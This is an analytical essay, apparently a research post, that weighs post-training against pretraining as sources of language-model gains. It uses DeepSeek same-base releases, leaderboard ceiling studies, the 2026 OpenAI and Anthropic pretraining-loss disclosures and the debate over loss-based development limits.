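The statement about R1-0528 is the clearest, and ModelScope, a Chinese model-hosting site, relays it in full. For V3-0324, the Chinese blog 苏米 relays DeepSeek's statement that the base is the same, and adds that the new version borrowed reinforcement learning techniques from R1. The V4-Flash statement comes from DeepSeek's developer documentation, as reported in Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Flash Model as China's AI Race Intensifies* (2026). V4-Pro is doubtful because DeepSeek describes the August version as built on the preview's "model structure", which neither establishes a shared base nor rules out continued pretraining.

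The first two rows are more closely related than they look. R1 was DeepSeek's first major reasoning model, and Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* traces it to the V3 base. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek R1 0528* names the same base for the revised version. DeepSeek therefore built four releases on one base between December 2024 and May 2025. These are its own scores for them, most of which appear in Microsoft's *DeepSeek V3 0324* and Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 0528*:

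| Release on the V3 base | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 75.9 | 59.1 | 39.6 |
| V3-0324 | 81.2 | 68.4 | 59.4 |
| R1 | 84.0 | 71.5 | 79.8 |
| R1-0528 | 85.0 | 81.0 | 91.4 |

(DeepSeek gives no year for the AIME scores in the first two rows, but they are presumably from the 2024 competition.)

From the first release to the last, post-training removed 86% of the failures on AIME, 54% on GPQA Diamond and 38% on MMLU-Pro. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gained least on broad knowledge exams, but its shared base with the earlier version was an inference, while DeepSeek has confirmed that its releases share a base. On SimpleQA's factual questions, R1-0528 scored slightly lower than R1 (27.8 vs. 30.1).

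Some steps in the table isolate the effect of training better than others. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers and V3 doesn't, so the step from V3 to R1 changed both the training and the computation per answer. V3-0324 is closer to a like-for-like revision of V3, and it gained 9.3 points on GPQA Diamond, almost exactly what R1-0528 gained over R1. But training borrowed from a reasoning model may well have taught V3-0324 to write out more reasoning too.

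### How much of R1-0528's gain came from longer answers

DeepSeek reports that accuracy rose from 70% to 87.5% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The average number of tokens per question rose from 12,000 to 23,000, and DeepSeek attributes the improvement to this deeper thinking.

The test settings were otherwise the same. DeepSeek gave both versions a limit of 64,000 tokens per answer and averaged 16 answers to each question. So the harness stayed fixed, as far as one can tell, while the computation nearly doubled. With P₁ and P₂ for the old and new post-training, and C₁ and C₂ for 12,000 and 23,000 tokens, the gain of 17.5 points splits into two parts:

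S(P₂, C₂) − S(P₁, C₁) = [S(P₂, C₂) − S(P₂, C₁)] + [S(P₂, C₁) − S(P₁, C₁)]

The first bracket is the new release's gain from longer answers, and the second is its gain at the old length. For example, if R1-0528 scored 80% when held to 12,000 tokens, longer answers would account for 7.5 points of the improvement and better use of the same number of tokens for the other 10. DeepSeek hasn't published that score, but anyone with enough hardware could measure it.

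A fair comparison would take some care, because cutting off a model that has learned to think for 23,000 tokens may interrupt it halfway through a solution and make it look worse than a model trained for short answers. A better experiment would run both releases at several lengths and compare the two curves. Another option is to give the old release two attempts, which take about as much computation as one attempt by the new release. If the attempts were independent and a perfect checker picked the right one, the old release would reach 1 − 0.3², or 91%. That figure is optimistic because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems and perfect checkers are rare. Still, it shows that doubling the computation might improve accuracy a lot even without new training.

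For a user who pays by the token, the gain looks smaller. The old release used about 17,000 tokens per correct answer (12,000 divided by 0.7) and the new one about 26,000, or 53% more. Each additional correct answer took about 63,000 more tokens.

AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems, so 17.5 points is about five of them. The difference is around 1.7 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent, although comparing them problem by problem would strengthen the evidence. The other competitions make chance an unlikely explanation, since the score on HMMT 2025, a harder contest, rose from 41.7% to 79.4%.

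R1-0528 removed 57% of R1's failures on the 2024 AIME and 58% on the 2025 AIME, which is some evidence that leaked problems don't explain the improvement. DeepSeek could have accidentally trained R1-0528 on the 2025 problems, because that competition took place after R1's release in January 2025 and before the revision's. The 2024 problems were public before either release, so we would expect a larger gap between the two figures if a leak had given the revision an advantage on the 2025 problems.

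### A revision that used fewer tokens

Longer answers don't always explain a new release's higher scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and the April preview through its own tests, and the new version improved on every test in the index while using 12% fewer output tokens (206 million, down from 234 million). According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, its overall score rose from 40 to 50, higher than the 44 scored by the preview of the much larger V4-Pro.

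The individual results again suggest that post-training added few facts. On Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, the share of correct answers didn't change. The hallucination rate, which is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining, fell by 12 points but was still very high at 84%. The score on GPQA Diamond rose by only 1 point, to 91%, but there was little room for improvement. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions, rose by 5 points to 37%.

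The gains were far larger on agent tasks, at least in DeepSeek's own tests. The score on Terminal Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 61.8 to 82.7, and the score on Cybergym, a cybersecurity test, rose from 38.7 to 76.7. The score on DeepSWE rose from 7.3 to 54.4, a jump so large that the base probably didn't learn most of the underlying programming in three months of extra post-training. More likely, the preview kept failing in some way that ruined long tasks, as GPT-4's raw base did in METR's harness. Reading the preview's failed attempts would be an easy way to check this guess.

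A difference in harness could also have contributed. DeepSeek says it ran the new version's programming tests in the minimal mode of its own harness, but doesn't say what it used for the preview. If it copied the preview's scores from an earlier test, the comparison reflects a change of harness as well as a change of model.

DeepSWE allows a rough comparison of the gains from better post-training and from a bigger base. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and V4-Flash has 284 billion. The Pro preview led the Flash preview by 5.5 points. SemiAnalysis lists a score of 62.7 for the revised Pro, 8.3 points above the revised Flash. The revisions added 47 points to Flash and 50 to Pro. If the harness was the same and both Pro versions have the same base, the revision raised scores on this test about six to nine times as much as the larger network did. A test of rare facts would probably give a very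 different ratio.

DeepSeek has disclosed how it trained the V4 preview but not what it changed for the July version. For the preview, it first trained more than ten specialist models, in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, each by supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It then merged them by on-policy distillation, in which the final model wrote its own answers and was trained to bring each one closer to what the relevant specialist would have written. If DeepSeek built the new Flash's specialists on V4-Pro, part of the gain would come from the larger model's pretraining.

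### Several recipes on one base

DeepSeek also ran a small experiment of this kind on Alibaba's 8-billion-weight Qwen3 base, training it on chains of reasoning generated by R1-0528. The resulting model scored 10 points higher on AIME 2024 than Alibaba's own post-trained version of that base. The gap is about three problems out of 30, and R1-0528 is some 80 times the size of the model trained on its output, so the result isn't evidence that DeepSeek had found a better way to train a model from scratch.

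*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) provides controlled evidence on the separate stages of training. The researchers trained more than 100 small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what data had gone into each base model. They pretrained models with 1 and 4 billion weights on educational web pages, then continued pretraining on 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematics. Next, they used supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 worked mathematics problems, and finally reinforcement learning on a separate 100,000, rewarding each correct answer.

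The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. "Other reasoning" covers code, logic, tables and common sense, none of which the researchers trained for after pretraining.

| Base and pretraining tokens | Mathematics, fine-tuned | After reinforcement learning | Other reasoning, fine-tuned | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 80 billion | 12.1 | 18.0 | 25.4 | 27.5 |
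| 1B, 160 billion | 12.8 | 17.5 | 23.8 | 28.2 |
| 1B, 320 billion | 14.1 | 20.1 | 25.3 | 28.3 |
| 4B, 80 billion | 11.3 | 15.7 | 24.8 | 28.2 |
| 4B, 160 billion | 22.0 | 27.8 | 27.9 | 29.6 |

Reinforcement learning raised mathematics scores by 4 to 6 points on every base. The larger network was no better than the small one after 80 billion tokens of pretraining, but after 160 billion it was 9 points ahead even before reinforcement learning. Here, better post-training and a better base both helped, and neither made the other unnecessary.

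Continued pretraining made the biggest difference. Without it, a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model solved 6% of the problems on a test of grade-school mathematics. After continued pretraining on 42 billion tokens of mathematics and 8 billion of the original web text, which kept the model from forgetting what it had learned, the same fine-tuning produced a score of 21%. The 15-point gain isn't strictly comparable with the table because the test is different, but it suggests how much an observer could misjudge post-training by crediting it with the effects of continued pretraining. Reinforcement learning also helped more as the amount of mathematics in continued pretraining increased, and with none, it sometimes left the model worse than fine-tuning alone.

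Qi and colleagues found some support for the idea that reinforcement learning mainly elicits existing ability. When they extended it beyond four passes through a fixed set of problems, the share of correct answers among 16 attempts kept rising, but the model solved fewer problems at least once. It became more reliable on problems it could already solve and lost its occasional successes on others. In the main comparison, however, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from about 35% to 45% for the base model trained on 160 billion tokens, so it didn't simply reduce the range of problems the model could solve from the start.

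### Estimating the ceiling for a pretraining budget

A researcher can also ask what the best post-trained models achieve for a given amount of pretraining, rather than following one base. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with about 5,000 existing results, largely from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models that closed in March 2025. They also tested 2,400 more models in the same way, with releases up to March 2026. Many entries are fine-tuned versions of a few popular bases. Meta's Llama 3 8B alone accounts for 633 entries in their main dataset.

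They estimated each base's pretraining computation C as 6 × weights × tokens, the usual approximation. For each test, they then fitted an S-shaped curve for the score that a model near the top could be expected to reach:

ceiling(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz)), where z = log₁₀ C

Here y₀ is the lowest level of the curve, L is how far it can rise, and a and b set where it rises and how steeply. Zhang and colleagues wanted about 98% of models below the curve, whereas an ordinary regression would run through the middle of the points. They therefore penalized the curve 49 times as heavily for passing below a model as for passing the same distance above one.

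If Zhang and colleagues had used the single best model at each level of computation, one unusual score could have distorted their results. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 48% on the hardest MATH problems, while the next best model on the same base scored 8%. The high-scoring model has "Benchmaxx" in its name. Zhang and colleagues don't try to establish why it scored so high, but a real advance would normally show up in more than one model.

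At 10²⁴ operations, the estimated ceiling was 83% on IFEval (following precise instructions), 54% on the hardest MATH problems, 56% on MMLU-Pro and 42% on GPQA. To see whether the ceilings moved, the researchers divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next. On four of the six tests, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the share of new models below the old curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, and to a lesser extent IFEval, too many new models scored above it.

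*Executive summary*, an independent reanalysis of the published data, reproduced these results. On the two tests that moved, about 4.5% of the later models exceeded the earlier ceiling, instead of the expected 2%. Randomly shuffling the dates removed most of the difference between the moving and the stable tests, so the movement does seem to be connected with time. However, the reanalysis rests on only three comparisons between periods, and it had to exclude about a fifth of the leaderboard models because it lacked information about their pretraining.

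The change looks much larger over the whole dataset. For a model with 13 billion weights, the estimated ceiling rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Post-training doesn't account for all of that, because models of the same size can differ greatly in how much pretraining they received. Training a 13-billion-weight network takes about 1.6 × 10²³ operations on 2 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁴ on 15 trillion. Developers also improved their pretraining data over those years. Among the newest models, the MATH ceiling rose mainly for bases with a lot of pretraining and hardly at all for those with little.

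The researchers came closer to isolating the effect of post-training when they subtracted each base model's score from that of the best model built on it. The differences were largest on IFEval and MATH and much smaller on the other four tests. Taking the best of many fine-tuned versions exaggerates the gain somewhat, for the same reason that testing 27 private variants can inflate an arena score.

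This agrees with the DeepSeek results for MMLU-Pro but not for GPQA, where scores spanned 22 points across four rounds of post-training on one base. The leaderboard's test method probably explains the difference. It scores multiple-choice tests, including GPQA, by checking which option the model gives the highest probability, without letting it write out any reasoning. The ceiling moved only on IFEval and MATH, which require a written answer. DeepSeek's V3 base took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain (counting only the 37 billion weights active for each token), and R1-0528, built on that base, scored 81% on GPQA Diamond, nearly double the leaderboard's ceiling of 42% at 10²⁴. The questions differ somewhat and V3 had more pretraining, but neither seems enough to explain such a large gap. The ceiling therefore applies to post-training under the leaderboard's test conditions, and a model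 allowed to reason before answering can score well above it.

### Applying the results to the largest closed models

The most common bases in the leaderboard data range from half a billion to 72 billion weights, and many of the people who fine-tuned them had small budgets. A score that 98% of such models fail to reach may be routine for a company that spends heavily on reinforcement learning, so the estimated ceilings are probably too low for OpenAI or Anthropic. EvoLM is even less representative of these companies' models, since its best model solved 28% of its mathematics problems, and training that sharpens a weak model may affect a strong one differently.

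Zhang and colleagues tried their method on leading models, including closed ones, for which estimates of pretraining computation were available. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose with pretraining computation along a similar curve, but scores on the hardest MATH problems and on practice AIME problems showed no clear relationship with it. This could be because differences in post-training now matter more than pretraining on those tests, but there were few models, and several might have been close to full marks.

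They also looked for signs that companies had trained on AIME 2025 after its publication. Across 90 models, they checked whether those released after the competition did better on it than their scores on an older mathematics test would predict. They found a small shift towards better scores, but it could easily have been chance (p = 0.15). This is no good evidence of widespread leakage, though the check could have missed a modest amount.

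Open-weight developers can also learn from stronger models, as the Qwen3 experiment shows. A company with the strongest model can't improve it by imitating another company's model, so it has to rely on reinforcement learning, human feedback or larger models of its own. The same gains might therefore take the leading company more time and money than they take a follower.

The DeepSeek revisions best connect the two groups, because V3 and V4 are large models from a well-resourced company. But DeepSeek chose which versions to release and which scores to publish, and it probably wouldn't have released a revision that made a model worse. Its V3 pairs also date from the months when developers were first learning to train models to reason and unusually large gains were available. The V4-Flash revision suggests that big gains were still available in the summer of 2026, at least on agent tasks. It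 is harder to know whether OpenAI or Anthropic had already made most of the equivalent gains before their first release on a new base.

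## Comparing models with equal pretraining loss

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their base models private, so outsiders can't check their revisions as closely as DeepSeek's. But in late 2026 both companies published the pretraining losses of their models, which allows a looser comparison. We can compare the scores of releases whose bases predict text equally well, rather than releases with the same base.

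### What the looser comparison gains and loses

The main advantage of comparing models with equal pretraining loss is that it can include more models than a same-base comparison, because it requires only each model's loss rather than evidence about where each release came from. The models can be of different sizes, from different years and, if someone measures their loss on the same text, from different companies.

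Loss is also a better way to group models than pretraining computation, which Zhang and colleagues used to estimate their ceilings. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that loss now reflects a model's ability far better than computation does because algorithms have improved so fast, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's figures. Two base models pretrained with the same amount of computation, one in 2023 and the other in 2026, could differ greatly in quality, and their losses should reflect that difference.

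Equal loss doesn't imply a shared base. GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's test text was about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and GPT-4o's was 0.904. But the two models use different tokenizers, which makes a shared base very unlikely.

Loss is an average, so two models with equal loss can differ greatly on parts of the text. Suppose half of a test text is routine code and half is unusual. A model with a loss of 0.6 on the routine half and 1.2 on the unusual half has the same overall loss as a model with 0.9 on both. The second model might do much better on hard problems, even with identical post-training.

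In the notation used for same-base comparisons, with the harness and computation held fixed, the difference between two releases is

S(B₂, P₂) − S(B₁, P₁) = [S(B₂, P₂) − S(B₁, P₂)] + [S(B₁, P₂) − S(B₁, P₁)]

The bracket containing both bases is exactly zero if the releases share a base. If the bases only have equal loss, we have to hope that it is small. Averaging over many models helps if the errors go in both directions, but not if newer bases are consistently better than older ones with the same loss.

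### The two disclosures

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same code, which it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest public model, had 0.761, and an unreleased model from November had 0.732. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 48% for the unreleased model.

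The disclosure was part of Pachocki's proposal that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring what their models do. Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's losses, which fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. Anthropic's best internal model had a loss of 0.225.

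Claude's losses look far lower than GPT's only because each company measured loss on its own code. oaoage reports that only the slopes of the loss curves can be compared directly. Even that comparison needs some care, because if half of one company's test text were boilerplate that every model predicted perfectly, its curve would be half as steep for the same progress on the rest.

Kaplan also compared the losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added its own benchmarks, so the index now draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, though they are close for some of the older models. Epoch AI and Anthropic both give the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.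 They give the second version 133 and 132.9, and o3 147.1 and 149, respectively.

These are the most useful pairs of figures, as 机器之心 gives them. "Claude 3.6" is the October 2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Loss | Test text | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | OpenAI's code | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | OpenAI's code | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | OpenAI's code | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | OpenAI's code | 137 |
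| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | OpenAI's code | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | Anthropic's code | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | Anthropic's code | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | Anthropic's code | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | Anthropic's code | 177.4 |
| Internal Claude, August 2026 | 0.238 | Anthropic's code | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | Anthropic's code | 179.4 |

Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models in their public setup, so the index scores are safer to compare within each company than between the two.

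### Large gains at almost the same loss

The index score rose by 22 points in the eleven months from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss fell by only 0.002. It rose by 10.5 points in the eight months from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no change in loss to three decimal places. A model can evidently improve a lot on benchmarks without its base getting better at predicting text.

In these two series, equal loss probably reflects a shared or slightly updated base. AI Futures Project's best guess, in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, is that most of OpenAI's models are modifications of one another, that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 are bases, and that OpenAI made its o-series by training existing bases to reason. If o1 was built on GPT-4o's base, its 15.5-point lead over GPT-4o comes from comparing two models with the same base. But as with DeepSeek's V3 and R1, the lead combines the effects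 of new training and longer reasoning.

GPT-4.5 makes the comparison more interesting, because OpenAI gave it a better base but did not train it to reason at length. Schulman's claim about GPT-4 would have required a table of two bases and two kinds of post-training to check. The new figures supply three of the four entries in such a table for a later pair of bases:

| | Ordinary post-training | Reasoning training |
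|---|---|---|
| Loss of about 0.90 | 127 (GPT-4o) | 149 (o3) |
| Loss of 0.876 | 137 (GPT-4.5) | unknown |

Here the better base added 10 points and the reasoning training added 22. If the two gains added up, GPT-4.5 with o3's training would have scored 159. The score would have been lower if the gains partly overlapped, and higher if a better base learns more from reinforcement learning. The 10 points may overstate the base's effect, since GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o and OpenAI had probably improved its ordinary post-training by then.

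Kaplan uses the same figures to argue against a limit based on loss alone. Such a limit would stop GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher on the index (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). This is a strong argument against using loss as the only measure, but a weaker one about which model was more dangerous, because the index mostly measures test performance and the two models have different strengths.

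Anthropic's newest models show a smaller effect of the same kind. Fable 5.2 scores 3.6 points above the internal model from August, with a loss only 0.001 lower. Opus 5.5 has a higher loss than that internal model but still scores 1.6 points above it. These gaps are about the size of the uncertainty in a typical index score, so they are much weaker evidence than the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3. The August model may also have been an unfinished version of something Anthropic later released.

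### How fast open-weight models improve at a given loss

The figures from the two companies come from a handful of models that Kaplan chose to make a point. Ivanov published a broader analysis on November 30. He took every reasoning model with public weights that had both an ECI score and an available base, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too big for his machine. That left 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and one trillion weights. He measured the loss of each base on the same texts and fitted

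ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c estimates how much higher a model would score than another with equal loss released a year earlier. Ivanov's estimate is 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. Loss and date together account for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90).

He then needed an overall rate of progress to compare this with. Using Epoch AI's method for tracking the best score over time, he found that the leading open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year (90% interval 11.6 to 14.9). The share is

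6.9 / 13.3 = 0.52

or 52%, with an interval from 35 to 75%. Dividing 4.8 and 9.0 by 13.3 would give a narrower range, from 36 to 68%, so Ivanov presumably also allowed for the uncertainty in the 13.3. The choice of denominator matters too. Epoch AI's trend for all leading models is 16.6 points a year, and dividing by that would give 42%.

The 52% includes everything that raised scores without lowering the loss on Ivanov's texts, so it should not be read as the share of progress due to post-training. Reinforcement learning contributes to it, as does the additional reasoning that newer models do before they answer. Better pretraining data could also contribute, if the data taught something useful that ordinary text rarely tests. A small new model distilled from a much stronger one will also score higher than its own loss would predict, but some of that gain comes from the stronger model's pretraining.

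The regression may also overstate the effect of release date, because loss is an imperfect measure of how good a base model is. If base models have improved over time in ways that loss doesn't measure, the regression will attribute that improvement to the date, and 6.9 will be too high an estimate of what later training added. If every newer model also had a lower loss, it would be impossible to separate the effect of loss from that of time. The wide range of model sizes makes this easier, because a small recent model can have the same loss as a large older one.

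Nineteen models is still a small sample, and the models may not be fully independent. If several releases share a base, as R1 and R1-0528 do, or learned from the same stronger model, the interval understates the uncertainty. Ivanov found that simple changes to the method made little difference. Restricting the analysis to one developer's models could change the result more, though 52% stayed within the error bars. That is only mildly reassuring, since error bars widen with fewer models.

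The ratio also depends on how the index is scaled. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Doubling every score would leave Ivanov's 52% unchanged, because both rates would double. But stretching only the top of the scale could change it, because the models used to estimate the two rates have different spreads of scores.

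Ivanov concludes that if the result carries over to the leading closed models, the limit on loss that Pachocki proposes could at most halve the speed of progress. He stresses that this is far from certain, and the estimate could be wrong in either direction. With pretraining capped, companies would put more money and people into reinforcement learning, which could speed up progress at a fixed loss. But they would also run out of stronger models to learn from, and some gains from reinforcement learning may depend on having a better base model every year.

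The closed models in Kaplan's comparison improved much faster than 6.9 points a year. Scores rose by about 24 points a year from GPT-4o to o3 and by about 15 from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet. But both series include the switch to long reasoning, which brought a large and possibly one-time gain. Ivanov included only reasoning models, so his rate excludes that gain.

### Whether loss on code is a fair measure

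OpenAI's test text is entirely its own code. Ivanov reports a criticism, which he links to the philosopher Toby Ord, that loss on code may have fallen faster than loss on text in general because companies have emphasized code more when training recent models. Two models with equal loss on code could then have quite different abilities in other areas.

To check how much this matters, Ivanov measured loss on three mixtures of data (web text, code and miscellaneous material), with three datasets in each. All the text was newer than every model's knowledge cutoff, so the models could not have memorized it. Losses on the three mixtures were strongly correlated, and his main result hardly depended on which one he used. He concludes that the emphasis on code probably doesn't matter much.

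This answers the objection better for Ivanov's own regression than for OpenAI's curve. His models range from 8 billion to one trillion weights, and a large network usually predicts everything better than a small one. That alone would produce a strong correlation between loss on code and loss on web text, even if every developer had been shifting its training toward code. Ivanov also found that losses on single datasets did not always agree as closely as losses on mixtures, and one company's codebase is more like a single dataset.

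Anthropic's figures offer weak evidence that something like this happened. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the index score rose by 10 points. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.141, about five times as much. At the same ratio, the better base model alone should have added about 50 points, but the score rose by only 27, even with the improvements in post-training. This would make sense if much of the newer models' lower loss came from more training on code, which improved general ability less. But the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 may have come partly from better post-training, and a point on the index may be harder to gain at higher scores. Publishing the same models' losses on web text, or on books and scientific papers, would help settle this.

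Differences between tokenizers are easier to correct for, usually by dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens. In "I really like chocolate", the three words after "I" have 21 characters, including the spaces between them, so their total loss of 6.91 comes to 0.33 per character whether the tokenizer splits "chocolate" into one token or two. Ivanov normalized his losses to make them independent of the tokenizer. If GPT-4o, o1 and o3 share a base, they would also share its tokenizer, so comparing them shouldn't need this correction.

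A small test text would be a problem if chance could produce the differences in loss between models. The standard error of an average loss is roughly the standard deviation of the loss per token divided by √T, where T is the number of tokens. With a standard deviation of 1.5 and a million tokens, it would be 0.0015, almost as large as the difference of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3. Most of that error cancels when both models are tested on the same tokens, but neighboring tokens are not independent, which increases the error again. Even so, chance could hardly explain the difference of 0.14 between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the choice of text is a bigger concern than its size.

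Developers can also raise a loss figure without making the finished assistant worse. Ivanov gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any text that contains one, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. According to 机器之心, Kaplan mentions more realistic methods:

- Developers usually shrink the size of the training steps toward the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A developer could change that schedule and get a higher loss at the end of pretraining.
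- A developer could add other goals to pretraining, or use a method such as text diffusion, which does not train the model simply to predict the next token.
- The test text could be in a different format from the training text, which makes it harder to predict.

Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company could make its loss figure look worse with almost no harm to its business. Making a model look weak on the ECI would be much harder without selling a weaker product or lying about the results.

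This is a serious problem for a limit on loss but a smaller one for comparing past models, because OpenAI had no such limit to avoid when it trained GPT-4o and o3. Still, a company may change its training method for legitimate reasons, and two base models with equal losses may then differ in quality.

### METR's explanation of the 2026 acceleration

If loss and capability moved together, a sudden improvement in one should show up in the other. The OpenAI figures provide a test of this. In METR's analysis of November 24, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the figures, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

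Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for the ratio as four to ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted. If we date GPT-3.5 to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, a straight line from there to o3 falls by about 0.037 a year, and the pace in 2026 is only about four times as fast. The fit matters because most of the early progress came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. From GPT-4 to o3, the loss fell by less than 0.01 in two years.

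That long flat stretch suggests a fairly ordinary explanation for the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, the code name for a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and used computing power it already had. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

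Anthropic's curve is a useful check on gw's explanation because Anthropic had no comparable pause. METR added in an update that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling before then. It fell by 0.063 from the first Claude in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell by 0.025 from Mythos Preview to the internal model of November, or 0.043 a year. The second rate is about twice the first, but the comparison favors 2026 because it ends with an internal model that is ahead of anything released. gw's explanation therefore probably accounts for a good part of OpenAI's acceleration, if not all of it.

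METR found no matching acceleration in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index. The reverse happened in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. OpenAI's loss barely changed over the next 12 months.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, noticed that the 2024 acceleration was specific to OpenAI. Its best scores began to rise about twice as fast in that year, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both may have had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. The loss figures support this for OpenAI, since its scores took off while its pretraining loss stood still. They are less helpful for Anthropic, whose loss was already falling, so better bases could have contributed there too. The Effective Altruism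 Forum post adds a caution that applies to both. When different measures speed up together, the cause may be a common flaw in how they measure progress, because developers and testers choose benchmarks with current models in mind.

According to Techkoll, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggested on December 5 that the mismatch may arise because models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens. Using them better can raise benchmark scores even if the base model's loss hardly changes. Both indexes let models use as many tokens as are helpful, so their scores reflect this skill as well as the quality of the base model.

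The index could rise steadily while the causes of the rise changed. Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI's models gained 2 points a year from better base models and 13 from better use of long reasoning in 2024 and 2025, then 10 from better base models and 5 from reasoning in 2026. The index would rise 15 points every year, even though the contribution of pretraining had grown fivefold.

The explanation fits the big jump from GPT-4o to o3, but METR offers it as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. It also requires that progress in reasoning slowed about as much as progress in pretraining sped up, which would be something of a coincidence. One could test it by running OpenAI's models on the same benchmarks with a tight limit on output tokens. If METR is right, scores under that limit should follow pretraining loss more closely, with little improvement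 from GPT-4o to o3 and a clear acceleration in 2026.

### Pachocki and Kaplan on what later training adds

Pachocki describes pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and later methods as mostly "harnessing" it. Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning made models much more capable with almost no change in loss, and that loss therefore misses much of what makes models capable. Both views could be true. GPT-4o's base may have had most of what it needed to reach o3's scores, and reinforcement learning may have been the only way to make use of it.

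Pachocki's remark that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity can also support either side. It could mean that pretraining gives a model something that thinking for longer can't replace. It also means that loss doesn't measure the ability to reason before answering, which often makes a model far better at exams and software work.

His best example is a model with a loss of about 0.76, which he says started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. The timing suggests a better base mattered. But OpenAI had also had years to improve its reinforcement learning by then, so the example can't show that a base with that loss would have been enough without those improvements, or that the same training would have failed on a base with a loss of 0.90.

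Despite his objection, Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He proposes to keep tracking loss as an early warning, along with capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The disagreement is mostly about whether loss should be the central measure for setting limits.

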